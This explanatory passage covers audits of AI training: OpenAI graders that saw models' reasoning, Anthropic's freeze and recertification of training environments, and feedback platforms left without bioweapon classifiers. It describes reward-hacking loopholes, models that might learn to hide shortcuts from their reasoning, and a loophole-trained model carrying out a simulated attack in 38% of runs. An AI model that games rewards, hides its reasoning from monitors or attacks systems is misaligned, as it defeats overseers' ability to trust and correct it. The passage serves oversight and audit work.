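This test can miss a reward program that receives the reasoning but seldom uses it. OpenAI built a system to detect exposed reasoning automatically and ran it over past training runs. The company found that some of the AI models it uses as graders had received the reasoning of the models they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, so a test that checked only for changes in scores could have missed the exposure.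 Checking whether the reasoning appears anywhere in the grader's input is more sensitive, because the result doesn't depend on how the grader uses the reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but notes that differences in wording alone might make two versions of a grader disagree in 3% of cases, which would hide a 1% effect. Even an effect that small could teach a model to leave something out of its reasoning over a large enough training run. When a retrospective audit finds a fault of this kind, it may be impossible to tell how much harm the fault did.

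Exposed reasoning can also mislead a later audit. If a developer accidentally penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning them but keep taking them. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would then conclude that the model had improved.

### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to its production models' training environments for about a month. Its staff rebuilt the underlying software, and environment owners tested and fixed their own environments. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every fixed environment to pass certification again before it could enter another training run.

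Automated and human checks during the freeze flagged over 10% of the environments. The problems included broken tasks, wrong settings and loopholes that let a model earn its reward without doing the work. Of the figures in these reviews, this is the closest to a failure rate for self-certified work, and it is more than five times the 2% assumed for the invented laboratory. The comparison is loose because Anthropic was looking for any defect rather than false statements, though the owners had presumably believed that their environments worked.

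With a failure rate that high, a small random sample would have been enough to reveal the problem. A sample of 29 environments would have had a 95% chance of including a faulty one, and a sample of 250 would have estimated the rate to within about four percentage points. But sampling would have left most of the faulty environments in use, so Anthropic needed the full review to repair them.

The faults were worth repairing. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with known loopholes, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested did so in any run.

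Anthropic also found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed valid automated flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than they should have been. If software flags 90% of faulty environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags, the overall sensitivity falls to 72%. The invented laboratory would want people to check an AI reviewer's flags to remove false alarms, but those checks can also remove valid flags.

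Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A laboratory could also recheck dismissed flags. If reviewers dismissed 200 flags in a quarter and a second reviewer found that 6 of a random 40 were valid, the 200 would include about 30 faulty environments. The second reviewer should not be the person who built the environment or anyone waiting to train a model on it.

### Feedback platforms that were not on the list

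Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed the third case, which was neither rare nor hard to recognise. Platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models had run for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Contractors held about 133 million conversations with the models in that time. Anthropic's earlier risk assessment had left the platforms out.

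In the cybersecurity evaluations, a 1% sample would probably have missed all six harmful runs. Here, a single randomly chosen conversation would have shown that the filters were off, if the auditor had checked which classifiers had run. But the platforms were not on the list used for sampling.

The Risk Report also disclosed other lapses. A commentary by thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has headings on training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and on unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A laboratory that built its sampling frame from its monitoring system would leave out agents like those, which most need an audit.

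To find what is missing from one list, auditors need a second list that somebody else compiled for another purpose. To find a missing filter, they could compare the number of requests the company's models answered with the number the filters screened. If the models answered 10 billion requests in a quarter and the filters screened 9.9 billion, auditors would need to explain the other 100 million. Making this comparison every quarter could have exposed the unfiltered platforms after about three months instead of eleven. Invoices from contractors and cloud providers are also useful, because suppliers usually record their work in order to get paid.

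Comparing two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many experiments are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked animals in a second. Suppose the invented laboratory's cluster records contain 4,800 experiments from a quarter, its network logs contain 4,500, and 4,400 appear in both. The estimated total is 4,800 × 4,500 ÷ 4,400, or about 4,909. The two lists together contain 4,900 different experiments, so about nine are probably missing from both.

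The estimate assumes that an experiment missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. But a platform that a contractor runs on its own machines could easily be missing from both the cluster records and the network logs, in which case the true number would be higher. The laboratory would be more likely to find such a platform in its accounting records.
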